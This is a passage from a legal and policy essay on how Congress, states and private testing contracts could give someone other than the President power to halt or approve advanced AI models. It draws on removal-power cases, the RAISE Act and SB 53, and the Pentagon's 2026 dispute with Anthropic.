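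The rule would also hold up safe models, and it would be easy to abuse. A President could deliberately keep the commission short of members to hurt the industry. With four loyal members, he could get his allies' models approved and leave a critic's application unanswered. Congress could require the commission to take applications in order and let a developer sue over a long delay. But a judge usually orders a late agency to make a decision without telling it what to decide, and a commission without a quorum couldn't obey.

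Requiring approval before release does not address a model that turns out to be dangerous later. Congress could therefore make each approval expire after a year or so and require the developer to show how the model had performed before renewing it. A President who emptied the commission would leave no one to renew approvals, which would stop his allies' models as well as everyone else's. But an expired approval could disrupt hospitals or companies that had built their systems around the model, so the law would need a way to wind down its use safely.

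A President could also leave the block in place and tell the Justice Department not to enforce it, as Trump did with the TikTok law. Congress can discourage developers from relying on such an order by setting large daily penalties. The government normally has five years to sue for civil penalties, so if a company released a model relying on a President's promise, the next administration could still sue it.

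### Written reasons and court review

If the law requires a public explanation for every halt and approval, new members can't reverse their predecessors' conclusion without giving reasons. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency may change its policy but must explain the change more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings. Suppose fired commissioners had found that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Their successors would have to explain what was wrong with the test, or why the safeguards were now good enough.

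Judges sometimes reject an explanation that does not match the evidence. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice Roberts concluded that the Commerce Secretary's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was contrived, and the Court rejected it. The challengers had internal documents showing how the Secretary reached his decision, and anyone challenging an AI approval would need similar records.

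A dispute about emergency contraception is closer to the AI problem because a political official overruled technical staff. In December 2011 the FDA was ready to let people of any age buy the Plan B One-Step pill without a prescription. Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius ordered it not to, and the FDA's commissioner published a statement explaining why she disagreed. In April 2013 Judge Edward Korman found that Sebelius's decision was politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and ordered the FDA to make emergency contraception available without age limits. The public record helped expose the decision, but the ruling came 16 months after it. If a court took that long to review an AI approval, the model might already be out of use.

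A halt is also easier to challenge in court than an approval. A developer that loses its main product can clearly sue, but someone who fears that an approved model will cause a disaster may lack standing, the right to sue, which requires a concrete injury. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the FDA's relaxed rules for the drug mifepristone. The Court dismissed their case because the rules did not require them to do anything and the harms they predicted were too speculative. Opponents of an AI release would probably face the same objection until the model had injured someone.

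Written reasons have little effect if they stay secret. In September 2026 the group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the lack of information about the administration's AI testing framework (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). Even if the test methods stay classified, the government could publish which model it tested, what kind of danger it found and who decided to allow or stop the release.

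### Whether the President should control a halt

The democratic argument for presidential control is that voters can punish a President, but not protected commissioners, for a bad decision. The practical arguments are that the President can draw on intelligence a technical commission may never see, coordinate a halt with export controls and diplomacy, and act within hours.

The Anthropic case gives this argument some support. Lutnick signed the letters himself, acted quickly and changed course within three weeks after customers and allies objected. If five protected commissioners had imposed the same broad restriction, the White House might have had no legal way to correct it.

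The case against it is that a President may want to help an ally, punish a critic or boost the economy before an election. He may also need a company's model for a military operation, or the industry's cooperation if he prefers voluntary agreements to regulation. Elections are a weak check on a decision when voters can't see the evidence, and they come too late if a disaster happens first.

Opponents of strict AI regulation can share this worry. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* treats the Anthropic restrictions as worse than a formal regulator. A company facing a published licensing rule can at least find out what it must do, but one that depends on a Secretary's discretion may conclude that political loyalty matters as much as safety. Trahan's office made a different argument about concentrated power in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), which defended letting state attorneys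 general enforce the June draft's rules so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure."

The disagreement is partly about which mistake seems more likely. People who worry most about unelected officials stopping useful technology will want the President to have the final decision, while those who think the greatest danger is a release that no later election can undo will want at least one obstacle that the President can't remove alone. The June episode does not settle this, because the models became available again and nobody has shown what would have happened if they had never been withdrawn.

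After *Slaughter*, Congress can't take the final decision away from officials the President controls unless it gives the decision to a court or passes a law for each model. It can still decide how much evidence a President needs. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which covers strikes that threaten national health or safety, is a useful precedent. The President must first appoint a board of inquiry, which reports the facts without recommendations. He may then ask a federal court to stop the strike, and the court must agree that the danger is serious enough. The injunction can last about 80 days. President George W. Bush used this procedure in 2002 to reopen the West Coast ports after employers locked out dockworkers.

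An AI law could let the President stop a model for a few days on his own authority, then require a published technical finding and a judge's approval to extend the stop. Such a law would have forced the government to defend its restrictions on Anthropic while still letting it respond quickly. It would not help if a President wanted to ignore a dangerous model, since he could choose never to start the process. For that case Congress would need the default block, with four votes required to lift it and no acting members allowed.

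## State regulators and private evaluators

The President can fire a Commerce Secretary for halting an AI model, but he can't fire a state official or the head of a private testing laboratory. Either could have the independence that a federal commission with the power to halt a model can't have under *Slaughter*. A state can back its evaluator with fines and court orders, though mostly within its own borders. A private laboratory usually has only the authority that a developer agrees to give it.

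### What a state may do

The removal cases from *Myers* to *Slaughter* all concerned federal officers, because Article II vests only the federal executive power in the President. In *Dreyer v. Illinois* (1902), the Supreme Court left each state to decide how to divide power among its branches. A state could therefore create the example evaluator, give it all four powers and let the governor remove its members only for neglect or misconduct, if the state's constitution allowed it.

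California's constitution gives a stronger version of this protection to members of the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electricity companies and driverless taxis. The governor appoints them, but only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote of each house, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption.

New York's constitution is less favorable to removal protection. The governor may remove most department heads "in a manner to be prescribed by law," so the legislature could probably require charges and a hearing but could not take the power away from the governor. The state once gave these officials more protection. In 1907 Governor Charles Evans Hughes, who later joined the unanimous opinion in *Humphrey's Executor* as Chief Justice, asked the state senate to remove the insurance superintendent, Otto Kelsey, and the senate refused.

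State courts can also read protection into a statute. In 2015 a Pennsylvania court ruled that Governor Tom Wolf could not dismiss the head of the state's open-records office at will, because the legislature had given the post a fixed term and wanted it to be independent. The reasoning was much like that in *Wiener*, which no longer helps a federal regulator.

States have also stopped AI products already in use. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a taxi company controlled by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide within days.

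### The California and New York laws

California and New York have both passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but neither has given any official comparable power over them.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stronger bill. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state attorney general enforces penalties of up to $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The governor can dismiss the head of the emergency office at will but cannot remove the attorney general, who is elected.

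New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Under the final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the office reports to the department's superintendent, whom the governor appoints. The text does not protect the office's head from dismissal. Developers pay for the office through fees, so it depends less on the annual state budget.

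The superintendent's office receives the reports, but the elected attorney general brings most of the lawsuits. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A governor who wanted to protect a company could press the superintendent, but could not stop the attorney general from suing. However, the attorney general might never learn of the problem, because the superintendent's office must consider passing incident reports on but does not have to do so, and the public can't obtain them under the state's open-records law. California also exempts such reports from its open-records law.

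New York's deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, as the bill's sponsor pointed out in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The New York law's closest thing to a halt power is a rule barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which mostly covers ownership and contact details. The state can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement, but it can't refuse permission to a developer that files correctly on the grounds that its model is dangerous.

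The legislature's original bill went further, barring developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and letting the attorney general seek an injunction. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Lawmakers agreed to bring the bill closer to California's law, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026. The governors of both states therefore influenced the law before there was a regulator they could remove.

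New York's attorney general may still be able to stop a model under an older state law that allows the attorney general to seek an injunction against repeated illegality in business. The RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law and makes it a violation for a developer to break its own published safety framework. If a developer did so repeatedly, a judge might order it to stop that conduct. Nobody has tried this, and a developer would argue that the legislature deliberately dropped injunctions from the final bill.

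### Federal attempts to override state laws

A President cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The only federal laws that override state law are the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations that Congress authorized. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court wrote that a federal agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it that power.

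In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI regulation. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The main court dispute is over Colorado, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* called the test case in October 2026. Colorado's original law covered automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, so a ruling on it might not settle much for frontier models.

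Congress could override the state laws but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The preemption covered laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues found that, by December, none of the three main federal proposals would have overridden stronger state laws.

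A state evaluator's independence therefore depends on Congress not overriding its authority. A single sentence in a federal statute could end a state halt order without anyone being fired. Even a federal law that did not mention the states could put a halt order at risk, because the developer of a federally approved model would argue that the halt conflicted with the approval. To rule out that argument, Congress would need to state explicitly that approval did not displace state law.

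### A contract to pause

If a developer hires a testing laboratory and promises to pause any model the laboratory finds to have crossed a danger threshold, nobody is using government power. The Constitution's rules on appointment and removal therefore do not apply, and the President has no official to dismiss.

If the developer broke its promise, the laboratory could sue, but the laboratory would have lost little money, so ordinary damages would be small. It would need a court order requiring the developer to keep the promise. Judges issue such orders when money is a poor remedy, and an order to switch something off is easier to supervise than one to build something. The contract could instead set a large payment for a breach, but courts refuse to enforce a payment that is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss, and it is hard to estimate the loss from a catastrophe that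 has not happened.

Businesses with more at stake could enforce a pause more effectively. Without suing first, an insurer could cancel its coverage if the developer ignored a finding, and a cloud company could cut off computing power, if their own contracts allowed it. Members of the public could usually sue only if the contract gave them that right.

Contracts of this kind are also easy to change or end. The developer and the laboratory can change the terms by agreement, and the laboratory may agree because the developer pays it. The developer can also wait for the contract to expire and hire a more lenient tester, or break the contract and pay damages. If the developer is failing, a bankruptcy court may let it abandon the contract. A long contract that the parties can't amend without an outsider's consent would be safer.

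In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions with OpenAI before letting it restructure its business. A safety committee of the company's nonprofit parent kept the authority to halt a model's release, even if the model met OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's members are directors of the nonprofit, so it is not an outside evaluator, and their colleagues may share the company's interest in a release. But a state official who supervises charities has more power to insist on this arrangement than a testing laboratory that depends on the company for its next contract.

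Federal law can also override a private promise. The Constitution forbids states, but not Congress, to impair contracts. The President may not need a new law, because the Defense Production Act already lets him require companies to fill orders for national defense and shields them from liability for obeying. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its models without the company's restrictions. Whether the Act reaches that far is unsettled, but a developer that wanted to escape a pause might put up little resistance to such an order.

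### When federal law makes a private finding binding

Congress could make the pause mandatory by requiring developers to obey a private laboratory's finding. That would raise the problem of private delegation, the transfer of government power to people outside the government. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it allowed private boards to propose coal prices because a federal commission decided whether to adopt them.

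*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied the same idea to telephone subsidies. Phone companies pay into a fund that supports service for rural areas, schools and poorer households. A private nonprofit company estimates the fund's costs each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimates to set how much the companies pay. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that a private company was in effect setting a tax.

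The Court upheld the system by six votes to three. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that the company played an advisory role and the commission kept the power to decide, even though the commission's rules let the figures take effect if it does nothing for 14 days. Justice Jackson joined the majority but doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation.

An AI law could borrow the 14-day rule. A laboratory's finding, like the protected director's, would then halt a model unless the Commerce Secretary rejected it in time. But deciding whether a model is too dangerous to run leaves more room for judgment than estimating next quarter's subsidies. A court might want evidence that the Secretary had considered the finding, especially since a halt could close a business.

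*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) concerned the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private corporation that disciplines stockbrokers under the supervision of the SEC. Most brokerage firms must belong to FINRA to do business with the public. FINRA accused Alpine of breaking an earlier order and started a fast-track proceeding to expel it. An expulsion could have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, and Alpine might have gone out of business before it could win an appeal.

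The D.C. Circuit held that Alpine would probably win its private delegation claim. It barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to seek review had passed, but it let the rest of the proceeding continue. The ruling was preliminary and concerned one kind of penalty, but a halt order closely resembles an expulsion. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole proceeding because he thought FINRA's hearing officers used executive power without answering to the President.

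Under *Alpine*, a private evaluator's finding probably could not stop a model at once. The model would keep running during the government's review, so the finding would not protect against an immediate danger. Congress could let the Secretary order a short halt on receiving the finding, so that a public official would make the binding decision.

Review brings back presidential control, since the President can fire the Secretary for accepting a finding. If Congress made the review a formality to avoid this, it would weaken the argument that the laboratory only advises. The laboratory would still have some protection, because the President could not dismiss the person who wrote the finding. But if laboratories needed a federal license, as in the FRONTIER Act, the threat of losing it could put much the same pressure on them as the threat of being fired. Congress could limit revocation to cases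 of misconduct and require a hearing first. Courts have not decided whether *Slaughter* would allow that, though a licensee is not normally a federal officer.

Congress also cannot avoid the removal rules by creating a corporation and calling it private. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for constitutional purposes because Congress had created it to pursue public goals and the President appointed most of its directors.

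### Pressure without the power to fire

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what a President can do to a private company that refuses him. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27, 2026, to agree, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

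Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products that afternoon and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it, even on work unrelated to defense. The following week the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) noted that this was the first such designation of an American company. Trump's order also reached agencies that Congress had meant to keep at a distance from the President. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to authorize a Claude model the day after it was issued, and the SEC told its staff to remove Claude from its website.

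The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had punished it for criticizing official policy, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. In it, an official warned of hidden backdoors, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach or alter a model once the military was using it. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, the same official told Anthropic the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

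On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, who had also written the decision against Gwynne Wilcox of the labor board, wrote the majority opinion. He read the second statute to cover anyone able to interfere with a system, whatever the motive, writing that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes this passage in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with deceptive, hostile acts and not with a supplier that openly enforces its contract terms.

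The courts split partly because the statute before Lin refers to sabotage by an "adversary" and the one before Katsas does not. But Katsas also found no constitutional violation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the courts disagree about more than wording. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar panel decisions.

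*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a reasonable argument for the government's side, that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she objected to the much wider ban, under which Anthropic would have lost customers with no connection to national security.

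The D.C. Circuit's reading is a serious problem for pause contracts. Katsas took "deny" in the statute to mean declining to grant or allow something. If the military used a model, a developer that had promised to switch it off whenever an outside laboratory told it to could fit that description. The contract could exempt military systems, but those may be among the most dangerous. A developer might also decide not to sign. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits, but a small testing laboratory that lost its government work and its clients might close before a court ruled.

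State officials also face pressure. In October 2025, weeks after Trump publicly called for the prosecution of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, federal prosecutors obtained an indictment against her over a mortgage. She denied wrongdoing, and a judge dismissed the case in November because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful. James stayed in office throughout, which a federal commissioner in a similar dispute could not have been sure of doing.

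### The state and contract routes compared

| | State evaluator | Pause contract |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The President can't fire its head; the governor may be able to | The President can't fire the tester; the developer may stop hiring it |
| Legal force | Fines now; a binding halt if the state passes a stronger law | Damages or a court order, if someone with the right to sue does so |
| Reach | Developers and users with a link to the state | Anywhere the developer operates, but only for developers that sign |
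| How Washington could end it | An act of Congress | An act of Congress, or pressure on the developer |

A state halt would have the most effect in California, where several leading developers are based. New York could stop a company from offering a model to New Yorkers but probably not from training it in Texas. The Supreme Court has given states a fair amount of room to regulate what is sold within their borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states. No state could stop the federal government from running a model itself, and the RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

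The state route is the stronger of the two because it can bind a developer that does not want to be tested. But it requires a legislature to pass, and a governor to sign, a much tougher law than either existing one. Until then, the existing laws may be most useful for enforcing private promises. Both laws let the attorney general seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. If a developer promised in that framework to pause when an outside laboratory found that a threshold had been crossed, ignoring the finding would violate state law.

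The developer could still rewrite the framework. In New York it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders would at least learn that it had dropped the promise. The fines are also small. The laws apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million penalty would be less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of them.
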